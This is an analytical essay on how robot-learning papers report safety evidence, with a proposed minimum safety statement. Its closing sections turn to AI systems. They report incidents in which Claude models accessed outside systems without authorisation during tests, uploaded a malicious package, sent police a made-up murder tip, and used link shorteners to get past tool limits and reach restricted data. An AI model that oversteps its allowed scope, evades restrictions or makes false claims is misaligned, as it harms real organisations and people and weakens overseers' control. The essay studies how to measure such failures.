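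The distance limit also needs a clearer definition. Seo and colleagues derive the 0.65 m limit from the robot's bounding radius of 0.624 m, which suggests they measure from the robot's centre. But they define a collision as a reading below 0.15 m, and a point that close to the centre would be inside the robot. The two limits seem to use different reference points, and if so, it isn't clear how much room the robot left.

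In these trials, one trained policy drove past two fixed obstacles in one arena ten times without coming within the stated distance. Assuming the trials are independent, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it would come that close in at most 26 percent of such trials.

The paper is unusually open about the limits of its theorem. Under the theorem, an ideal policy, one that never leaves the estimated safe region, has no chance of entering the unsafe region if the estimate is good enough. The abstract includes the word "ideal", and the main text explains that the deployed policy isn't ideal because it chooses actions from a bell-shaped distribution that gives every action some probability.

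Seo and colleagues then measured the gap on six simulated tasks. The policy's action was outside the estimated safe region in 14.9 percent of steps on average, and in 38.2 percent on the worst task. Adding a correction that moves each action back towards the region reduced the average to 0.9 percent, with a small loss of performance. The paper gives no such figure for the robot.

The zero on hardware also looks less general in light of the larger simulated benchmark, where DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks. According to the paper's table, a version of DemoDICE met it on 32, although with lower returns. DexDICE's main advantage in these tests is better performance at about the same level of safety, which is consistent with the title's "reconciling safety and performance".

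### A strict guarantee and 354 collisions

The contrast between wording and results is sharpest in VLSA. Its introduction claims "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees". In simulated tests, with 1,600 episodes in each setting, the robot hit something in 22.1 percent of episodes when the arm could move its hand but not turn it, and in 31.1 percent when it could do both.

Both statements can be true because of the theorem's assumptions. The system first uses a vision-language model to identify the single most critical obstacle. Another network finds that object in the camera image, and depth sensors turn it into a cloud of points. The program fits one ellipsoid around the points and another around the robot's hand, and the filter keeps the two apart. The theorem assumes that the ellipsoid around the points completely encloses the obstacle.

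The software makes that assumption harder to meet because it discards the 20 percent of points farthest from the centre of the cloud to remove stray measurements. If some of those points belong to the obstacle, for example to the handle of a mug, the ellipsoid may be too small. The theorem also covers only the hand and one obstacle, so it doesn't rule out the robot's elbow hitting that obstacle or its hand hitting another.

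Hu and colleagues helpfully discuss why the robot didn't avoid every collision. They list misidentified obstacles, poor localisation, aggressive filtering of points and the unprotected parts of the arm, but don't say how many collisions each cause explains. In a simulator, where the exact shape of every object is available, they could have checked for each collision whether the ellipsoid enclosed the obstacle. A collision between the hand and a fully enclosed obstacle would point to a problem with the filter. Any other collision would point to a failed assumption or a part of the arm that the theorem doesn't cover.

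The filter is still a large improvement. Without it, the same vision-language-action model collided in more than 80 percent of episodes in both settings. The filtered robot also completed more tasks, partly because it no longer knocked over objects that then blocked its way. The paper gives OpenVLA-OFT, a competing model, an average collision-free rate of 5.7 percent with full movement, but the model's results on the four groups of tasks average 11.3 percent. Using the higher figure doesn't change the ranking.

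The team also ran two tasks on a physical arm, each with two arrangements of obstacles. The paper reports that the unfiltered model collided and the filtered one did not, and it refers to a video but doesn't give the number of trials. The hardware result therefore shows that the system can work on a real arm, but it doesn't support a failure rate. For the setting without rotation, "In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from about 81 to 22 percent of episodes" would be a strong and accurate claim that doesn't depend on a guarantee.

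### Lower cost, but how many unsafe episodes?

ShieldVLA addresses safety through training and has no filter when the robot is in use. During training, a learned critic estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation. If it can, training improves task performance, and if not, safety. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores by answering questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

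Tayal and Nambi count an episode as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation, so unsafe arrivals don't inflate the success rate. But they report the average safety cost, not the share of episodes with a violation. In the best of their five simulated environments, 68 percent of episodes were successful. The average safety cost doesn't show how many of the other 32 percent were unsafe and how many were safe but didn't reach the goal.

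Some of the wording also overstates the results. According to the text, the method matched a version with perfect cost information "by achieving zero cost", but the table shows costs of 1.3 and 1.13. The abstract reports an average cost reduction of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method, but the published results give 47 percent if each environment counts equally and 55 percent if the costs are added first. The claimed gain of 0.13 in success rate does follow from the table.

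The paper is more careful elsewhere. It states that the critic contains estimation errors and that the evidence for safety is empirical, and it lists tests on physical robots as a next step. It also reports that replacing the detailed image scores with a simple collision signal reduced the safety cost from 6.9 to 2.8 in one environment and from 3.5 to 1.2 in another, but lowered the success rate. The final design therefore accepts more risk in return for completing more tasks.

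### Does strong wording go with strong evidence?

Of the eight papers, Yun and colleagues and Hu and colleagues use the strongest wording. Yun and colleagues report no failures in 20,000 simulated episodes, while Hu and colleagues report hundreds. Neither paper contains a counted hardware trial. Shithil and Liu provide the most extensive hardware evidence but claim no guarantee.

Among the five papers, stronger wording seems to go with weaker hardware evidence, but hardware evidence alone is an unfair measure of the papers that prove theorems. Proofs need equations, and a simulator's equations are known exactly. Researchers who train on real robots work on contact and friction, for which nobody has exact equations. The pattern may therefore reflect how the two groups work rather than a habit of exaggeration, and five hand-picked papers aren't enough to tell which.

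The three papers with theorems differ in how well the main assumption held in their experiments. In the PS2-RL tests it was true by design, and the robots stayed safe, as the theorem predicts. In the DexDICE benchmark the assumption failed in about one step in seven, a rate the paper measured and reported. The VLSA paper attributes many of its collisions to failures of the assumption but doesn't measure how often it failed. All three theorems could be correct, but the presence of a theorem doesn't show how safe the robots were in tests. Their records range from no failures in 10,000 episodes to collisions in almost a third of episodes.

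## What reporting rules would make safety claims comparable?

Nobody can rank the five papers by safety because each omits a different number, such as the share of episodes with a violation or the number of hardware trials. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues, 2019) called for standardised evaluation and proper statistics for learning on real robots. Three later proposals are much more detailed, although they focus on success rates rather than safety.

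### Success criteria written in advance

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, paused for a few seconds, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of them called this a failure and the other called it a success. The paper therefore recommends that the behaviour's designer write the success criterion before the trials and that someone else score them. A scorer who didn't write the criterion is more likely to notice where it is ambiguous.

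They also recommend matching the starting conditions with an image overlay, and running competing policies in mixed order in one session without telling the scorer which is which. For example, two policies for folding a T-shirt succeeded in 72 and 80 percent of trials, but whether a trial succeeded depended mostly on how the shirt lay at the start. Both policies always succeeded from three of the five arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. After someone later reorganised the laboratory, the first policy went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in eight, from the same arrangements. A collision rate measured in one room may therefore not hold in another.

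During each trial, the scorer fills in a rubric of yes-or-no questions, which can include whether the robot collided with anything. The table shows part of the rubric for a task in which two arms flip and serve a pancake. The last row gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound for each count.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Successes | 15 | 11 | 4 |
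| Trials with a collision | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the collision rate | 15.3% | 32.6% | 12.2% |

Policy C is by far the worst at serving pancakes, yet it has the lowest upper bound on collision rate. This is only because it ran the most trials. The two collisions are also weak evidence against policy B, because both would fall among B's trials 17 percent of the time if B and C were equally safe. Readers can calculate this because the rubric gives counts instead of percentages.

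A program can do some of the scoring. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest writing criteria in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how measurements change over time. For the rule "always stay at least 30 cm from people", the program finds the smallest distance in the trial and subtracts 30 cm. A negative result means the robot broke the rule, and its size shows by how much. If authors publish these margins, a reader who prefers a limit of 50 cm can recount the violations. But the margins need consistent units. In the paper's bowl-pushing example, trials without contact score about 80 on a contact sensor's scale, while trials with contact score near zero in metres, so averaging them would be meaningless.

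The paper ends with an example report on two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. Each policy ran 20 trials, two from each of ten starting positions, and the scorer didn't know which policy was running. Policy A succeeded 13 times and policy B 14 times, a difference too small to show which is better. But six of A's seven failures were missed grasps or drops, while B picked up the bar in every trial and failed six times by moving away from the tray or putting the bar in the wrong place. If both policies were equally prone to grasping failures, there would be only about a 1 percent chance of all six being A's. This difference hardly matters with an energy bar, but most people would prefer policy B for handling a kitchen knife. The researchers noticed the pattern after the trials, so they would need new trials to confirm it.

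However, the success criterion explicitly did not count collisions with other items as failures, and the report does not include a collision count, so someone could follow this model exactly without publishing anything about safety.

### The work before the measured trials

The 11-item report card that Domae and colleagues used in their audit is for models that researchers move from one robot to another. Authors list both robots, what they reused and changed, the new data they collected, calibration, hours of robot time, any interventions, final trials and causes of failure.

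Its most useful rule for safety is that authors list the trials they used to adjust the system separately from those they used to measure it. If a team got a clean set of trials only after several failed ones, readers would see the earlier sets listed as adjustment work and could judge how much luck contributed to the clean set.

Domae and colleagues also mark missing items as "N/R" (not reported) instead of leaving them out. Their worked example for OpenVLA gives the number of demonstrations per task (10 to 150) but not the resets or robot time. Three of the nine groups of methods they checked lacked details of setup or calibration.

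The card is too coarse for safety claims. It puts stops, unsafe contacts, interventions and recoveries on one line, without defining "unsafe" or grading severity. The line on causes is more helpful. Hu and colleagues listed four reasons why their robot still collided despite its filter, and a count for each would have shown whether to work on the cameras or the filter.

### Trial numbers for each kind of claim

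Unlike the two proposals, Abuelsamen specifies how many trials are needed, which depends on the claim. Reporting a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials per policy and task. Showing that one policy's success rate is 20 points higher than another's takes 57 matched pairs of trials, with both policies starting from the same condition in each pair.

Only pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails help to decide between them. If D is the share of such pairs and δ is the difference between the success rates, the usual formula for 80 percent power is

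n ≈ (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²))² / δ²

If two policies disagree on 30% of trials, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between them takes 57 paired trials. Abuelsamen assumed the 30% because the literature doesn't report how often two policies disagree.

The protocol has no entry for unsafe events, and 57 pairs would be far too few for most of them. If the old policy collides in 2 percent of trials and the new one never does, D and δ are both 0.02, and the formula gives about 390 pairs.

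For claims about unfamiliar objects, the protocol defines sample size as the number of objects, not the number of trials. Authors test 20 objects five times each for a preliminary result, and 93 objects to estimate the average success rate to within ten percentage points. This addresses the problem of 50 trials giving only as much information as 13 independent ones.

Abuelsamen also warns against judging a policy by the quantity it was trained to optimise. In PhysHOI, the imitation reward was highest when the simulated body never touched the object it was supposed to handle. Similarly, a policy penalised for triggering a collision sensor may learn to hit things where the sensor doesn't register, so the final collision count should come from a different measurement.

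Nobody has run the protocol yet. Abuelsamen compared twelve existing methods against it and found none with all the measurements for one complete entry.

### What the conferences ask for

Authors mostly report what reviewers demand. For its 2026 meeting, the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) told reviewers that tests on real hardware are the strongest evidence, and to be sceptical of strong real-world claims supported only by simulation. CoRL's *Instruction for Authors* also requires every paper to describe its assumptions and failure modes in a Limitations section.

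Both are sensible rules, but neither document mentions trial counts, confidence intervals or interventions. A team could satisfy them by running ten hardware trials, even if an operator rescued the robot in three of them.

The reviewer page for ICRA 2026, another large robotics conference, gives even less guidance on evidence. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Conferences & Workshops* explains the scoring scale and sets a minimum review length of 1,200 characters, but doesn't cover experiments. The society's robot learning journal expects tests on real hardware in addition to simulation, according to its *Information for Authors*.

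Robotics: Science and Systems is changing how it reviews papers. Under its 2027 *Call for Papers*, authors first submit their hypothesis and method, with experiments still missing or preliminary. Reviewers then specify which evaluations the final paper needs, and the conference promises not to reject papers for negative results. Reviewers could use this stage to set the definition of an unsafe event and the number of trials before anyone knows the outcome, though the conference doesn't ask them to in the call.

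### Crashes per million miles

Self-driving cars have a common unit of exposure, miles driven, which laboratory robots lack. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

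*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, builds its human baseline from police-reported crashes and state records of miles driven, matched to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operates. It also breaks the results down into eleven types of crash.

In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than the human baseline, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

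The first pair of numbers implies a human baseline of about 1,026 injury crashes (3.8 per million miles) and a Waymo count of about 185 (0.7 per million miles). With a count of 185, random variation would shift the reduction only within a range of about 79 to 85 percent. By the rule of three, a new company would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its cars have a lower injury crash rate than the human baseline.

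An independent study found a smaller advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million Waymo miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 per million for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two results are compatible because the institute counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt, and its data end in 2024.

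The average also hides a difference between cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of the four cities studied where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Austin accounts for less than 8 percent of Waymo's miles to date, so a poor record there would barely change the company's overall figure.

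Critics focus on the data behind the comparison. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data are easy to get for human drivers but much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles. The human baseline is also flawed because police records omit unreported crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But the baseline also includes people driving drunk or half asleep, and a passenger might reasonably want a comparison with a sober driver. Random variation in Waymo's count is only a few percentage points, so these questions matter more than another 100 million miles of driving would.

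Laboratory robots have no such baseline, because nobody records how often people make comparable mistakes, such as dropping a cup. But researchers could at least report unsafe events per hour of operation as well as per trial. The hourly rate would put a two-second drone flight and a ten-minute cleaning task on the same scale.

### The argument in a safety case

Waymo can count crashes because its cars are already on the road, but someone who wants to put a new robot into a building has to argue in advance that it is safe enough. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim rests on narrower claims, and each of those rests on evidence or on an assumption that the reader can inspect.

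Sinha and colleagues argue that a safety case for a general-purpose robot has to rely heavily on evaluation. Much of this evaluation has to take place outside real use, in written tests, simulations and a limited number of hardware trials. They want evaluation to continue after deployment, as it does for self-driving cars, and separate figures for failures of different severity.

Suppose a company builds a one-armed robot on wheels to clear cups from tables in a staff canteen. In 120 hardware trials, it never pressed on anyone with more than 140 N, the ISO figure for a clamped hand. By itself, this record only shows that the rate of such contacts is below 2.5 percent per trial. At 20 trials a day, there could still be one such contact every two days.

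A safety case can also argue from a hardware limit. The company limits the robot's speed in hardware, drives it at that speed into a force-measuring device in 30 positions, and measures a maximum force of 96 N. If the limiter works, and no reachable position produces much more force than those tested, the force will stay below 140 N however badly the learned policy behaves. The claim now depends mainly on a limiter that engineers can test in a day, and much less on a neural network that nobody can inspect.

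Writing the argument down also shows which hazards it doesn't cover. A force limit doesn't protect anyone from spilled hot coffee, so that hazard needs its own claim and evidence. A total of seven unsafe events could mean broken cups or broken fingers, so the results also have to separate events by severity.

### A minimum safety statement

A full safety case is too long for a conference paper, but its core fits in a table. The eight items below combine existing proposals, and no conference or standards body has adopted them. Fixing the events in advance comes from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, and grading them by severity comes from Sinha and colleagues. The conditions and interventions come from Domae and colleagues, the trial numbers and intervals from Abuelsamen, and the checks on assumptions from Kim's advice to researchers who publish safety theorems. The horizon measures exposure, as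 miles do in driving.

The right-hand column is for the canteen robot, and all its numbers are invented.

| Item | What the authors state | Canteen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe event | Each event, with its threshold and severity, fixed before the trials | Serious: more than 140 N on a person. Minor: any other touch. Property: a dropped cup |
| Conditions | Place, people, objects, policy version, any filter or limiter | One canteen at lunchtime, up to six adults, empty cups; one trained policy, unchanged throughout; speed limiter on |
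| Horizon | Length of a trial and total time | 3 minutes; 6 hours in all |
| Assumptions checked | What the safety argument assumes, and how anyone tested it | Contact force at full speed: 30 measurements, highest 96 N. Braking on a wet floor: not checked |
| Independent trials | How many, and what they have in common | 120, each with a new arrangement of cups and chairs; same robot and room |
| Interventions | Every stop or rescue, with the reason | 4 stops, in trials without a touch, because the arm was moving towards someone |
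| Bound | 95 percent upper bound for each event, alone and with interventions counted as events | Serious: 0 events, 2.5% (7.5% with stops). Minor: 1 event, 3.9% (8.6%). Property: 6 events, 9.6% |
| Simulated results | The same counts, kept apart from hardware | 5,000 trials: 15 minor touches, none serious |

The two figures for serious contact differ in whether an operator is standing by. With one, the rate is at most 2.5 percent per trial. Without one, any of the four stops might have ended in a serious contact, and the trials alone can't rule out a rate of 7.5 percent. The force measurements make a rate that high unlikely, but they depend on separate assumptions, so they have their own line.

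Reporting simulated trials separately makes an even larger difference. If the company pooled all 5,120 simulated and real trials, it could report an upper bound of 0.06 percent on the rate of serious contact instead of 2.5 percent. Nearly all of that improvement would come from a simulator whose contact forces nobody had compared with real ones.

A rival might report no serious contacts in 300 trials but set its threshold for a serious contact at 280 N. The statement doesn't make the two records comparable, but a reader can see at once that they aren't and ask for the peak forces. Similarly, a canteen manager who mops at noon can see the entry "not checked" for wet floors and ask about them.

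### Cost, incentives and other objections

The most obvious objection is the time required. Under Abuelsamen's protocol, comparing two policies on three tasks takes 342 trials in matched pairs and 600 with unfamiliar objects. At one minute per trial, all 942 would take about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring. Testing tendon-driven robot hands would probably take several days.

This is a fair objection to the protocol but not to the minimum statement, which requires no set number of trials. A team with ten trials and no unsafe events can report an upper bound of 25.9 percent. A team that runs the 942 trials can count unsafe events in them with no extra robot time. Each policy would complete 471 trials, and if none contained an unsafe event, the upper bound for that mixture of tasks would be about 0.6 percent. The correct bound would be somewhat higher because the trials share objects.

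Incentives are a harder problem, because a team that reports four stops looks worse than one that had ten and didn't mention them. Abuelsamen writes that reviewers would have to value 57 matched trials on one task above 20 unmatched trials on each of five tasks, and sees no sign of this happening. Even good voluntary rules will therefore probably spread slowly.

If disclosure is compulsory, researchers aren't penalised for disclosing before others do. CoRL already requires a Limitations section and tells reviewers that "a frank limitations section is a sign of a careful paper". Adding a line about trial counts and interventions to that requirement would be a small change. It would take a little space from the rest of the paper, because the section counts towards the eight-page limit and reviewers don't have to read appendices. A compulsory table could become a formality, with "not reported"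 in every row, but reviewers would at least see that the information was missing.

Hardware differences limit how comparable any reporting rule can make safety claims. Abuelsamen notes that two popular robot hands, the Allegro and the Inspire, differ by nearly a factor of three in the number of joints they can move. Complete safety statements for two policies, each run on a different hand, would not show which policy is safer, because the hands may explain the difference. To find out, researchers have to run both policies on the same robot. A buyer gets the hand and the policy together, so they can compare whole systems in newtons and events per hour, even across different machines.

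The last worry is that more reporting requirements will discourage early work. A student whose robot has opened a jar for the first time should not need a force sensor and 120 trials to publish the result. The simplest solution is to require the statement only from authors who call their robot or method safe in the title, abstract or conclusions, so that others can avoid the requirement by leaving out the word.

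### Items that cost almost nothing

The team already knows most of what the statement requires, including how long a trial lasted, how many trials it ran, whether a filter was on and whether someone stood by with a stop button. Defining the unsafe event takes some thought but no robot time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that the scorer has to be next to the robot anyway, so recording collisions and stops adds two entries per trial. If the record contains no failures, the bound takes one short calculation.

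Publishing the outcome of each trial takes little extra work, and it lets readers apply their own thresholds and check whether failures cluster on a few objects. Naming the exact version of the code is also easy. Abuelsamen found that in eight of 63 papers with readable code, a value in the released files differed from the one in the paper. If that value is a speed limit or a filter setting, the safety results may come from a robot configured differently from the one described.

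The expensive items are tests with new objects or in new rooms, and measurements such as braking distance on a wet floor. Authors who can't afford them can still report them as "not checked".

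## What do these habits suggest for reading safety claims about other AI systems?

Developers of chatbots and software agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) support their safety claims with much the same evidence as roboticists: mathematical arguments, failure counts and trials in artificial environments. Several cases from 2026 show how the reading habits from robotics apply to this evidence and where they need changing.

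### Guaranteed Safe AI

A safety theorem for a robot covers the robot's equations, and some researchers want proofs of the same kind for AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a safe system should come with three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
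- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the robot braking in front of a wall, the world model is the two equations for distance and speed, the specification is to stay in front of the wall, and the barrier inequality provides the verification. The AI system itself can remain opaque, like a learned policy behind a safety filter.

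Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this level of assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

The world model is most of the difficulty. It must include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the dangers, as when an engineer assumes a robot's brakes are weaker than they are. Engineers have written such models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings are well understood. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that writing them by hand will work for systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, and expect AI will have to help build those models.

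Suppose the specification is that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the world model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an easier rule, that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is also difficult.

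They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and simple enough to understand. They suggest that the world model include a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. Reachability analysis treats disturbances to a robot in the same way. The drawback is probably similar too, since a larger set leaves fewer permitted actions. For example, if the set includes misreading any instruction about medicine, the chatbot can't discuss doses at all.

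### Is the world too complex to model?

The paper answers the objection that no model of the world could ever be accurate enough. One reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

For an ε of one in a thousand and 1,000 steps, that is only 37 percent. Keeping it at 99 percent requires an ε of about one in 100,000, and evidence that ε is that small. If the evidence comes from testing, it takes about 300,000 independent steps without an error. The proof still leaves a need for trials, though they now test the model instead of the AI system.

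A second, weaker reply is that accurate models must be possible, because an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. But those predictions might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, and the verifier needs a model that people can trust. The system also needs to predict the results of only the plans it considers, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do.

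Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reply, but explicit assumptions help only if someone checks them. Kim complained that robotics researchers stated the barrier condition in their papers without verifying it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how an unchecked assumption can cause harm. It describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious package to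 PyPI, a public library of software, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

Nobody had claimed a proof of safety for these tests, but one would have been easy to write. If the world model assumes that the test environment has no outside connection, then no command can reach an outside computer, whatever the AI model does. The proof would have been valid, but its only assumption was false because the environment did have an outside connection. An engineer could have checked for one before each run by trying to load a web page from inside the environment.

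No such short list of checkable assumptions exists yet for a chatbot that talks to the public. Guaranteed Safe AI is still a research programme. *Funded projects*, from the British government research agency ARIA, lists teams it funds to work on formal verification and related mathematics. Judging by robotics, progress will probably be uneven, because proofs for one special class of systems have handled far more variables than general methods have. Proving that a program has no path to the internet is therefore a much more realistic goal than proving that its advice is harmless.

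### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

A record with no failures can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues slightly overstate what such a record shows when they write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without one. At 95 percent confidence, a million miles without a failure rules out only rates above three per million miles.

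Anthropic's September report covers a far larger record. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, each recording what a model wrote and did during a run. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

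If the transcripts were independent and the search missed nothing, four incidents would put the upper bound on the incident rate at about one per 50 million transcripts. That low figure is weak evidence of safety because most of the transcripts could not have contained such an incident. A model without internet access can't break into a real company's website, however badly it behaves, so its transcript adds to the total without testing anything.

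The first search was narrower, covering about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a still narrower test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organisations.

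| What goes into the total | Total | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts searched | 481 million | 4 incidents | 1 in 120 million |
| Transcripts flagged by the first scan | 9.2 million | 4 incidents | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 141,000 | 3 incidents | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's runs with internet access | 43 | 9 runs | 1 in 5 |

The rows don't measure the same thing. AISI counted runs, whereas Anthropic's "incident" can cover several, and the mix of models also differs. But the choice of total clearly affects the rate far more than random variation does. Anthropic ran its large search to find incidents, not to estimate a rate, so readers shouldn't use it to calculate one. For someone about to run a cybersecurity test with a live connection, AISI's 43 runs are more informative than the other 481 million transcripts.

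The search could also have missed cases. It found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all four. At 95 percent confidence, this check can't rule out that the search misses about half. Even that is optimistic, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like, and all of them came from tests built by the same partner.

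Reviewing all 9.2 million transcripts by hand was not feasible, since at one minute each it would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work. But a company can measure how well its automated search works by planting invented incidents among the real transcripts. If the search finds all of 59 varied, independently written examples, the company can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of incidents of that kind.

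### The model and the product built around it

In robotics, a safety result for a policy with its filter doesn't apply to the policy alone. Similarly, the model behind a chatbot usually runs with standing instructions and other safeguards on a company's website or app, but some of these may be missing when programmers use the model through a developer interface, or API.

This became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, commissioned a study of how seven AI products answer voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the study had collected 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races by late October. NPR, the US public radio network, then covered the results, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting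 Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them.

In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on these questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

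Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its research through the developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had checked Claude's answers through the interface against those on the website and found them comparable.

IFPG's comparison is the right kind of evidence, but its strength depends on how many questions it covered. The formula for matched pairs of robot trials also works for questions put to two versions of a chatbot. If only one of the two versions answers correctly on 30 percent of questions, detecting a ten-point difference in their error rates takes about 230 questions. A comparison using 20 or 30 questions would probably miss it. A ten-point difference would put Claude about level with Copilot but still well behind ChatGPT.

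Results from the developer interface also matter in their own right, because other companies build products on such interfaces. Those products may have safeguards that their builders added, or none.

The product can also change after the test. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. States United's *AI and Elections*, another study of voter questions, describes a change during the test. Around 2 February 2026, Google's AI began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, more noticeably for election queries than for others. An average over the whole period would describe neither version. Google's engineers had this problem with their foam dice, but a company can replace a chatbot overnight, whereas a robot wears out gradually.

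Testers sometimes remove safeguards deliberately. AISI switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general release models, so nine in 43 is not an estimate for those products. Testing without safeguards is still useful because they can fail or someone may get around them. As with robots, the clearest report would give the numbers both with and without safeguards.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

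A person standing next to a robot will usually notice if it collides with something, but an AI agent can do something wrong on a website without leaving any record that people check.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while carrying out an automated test on randomly selected web pages. The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

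The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to report it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, so they could not have found it sooner. If the company hadn't searched its transcripts, no one would have counted any false tips.

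The test's safety rules prohibited Claude from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. A scorer who checked the run against those rules might well have passed it.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic published on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

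- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages

Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. That may be correct, but it is a judgement about the cases found so far and can't be converted into a rate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Rijo adds that the company first looked for incidents as severe as the earlier break-ins, and only later for milder ones. The search was still under way when the report appeared, so the list will probably grow even if the models' behaviour improves.

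Incident counts from different AI companies are hard to compare because a company that reads its transcripts carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and a company that keeps no transcripts will find none. Counts from robot laboratories likewise depend on whether the laboratory records interventions, but a visitor there can at least watch a few trials.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Rijo, the company says its new tools blocked every case in the report. That test is necessary but weak, because the developers knew those cases in advance. Blocking planted cases that the developers hadn't seen would be better evidence.

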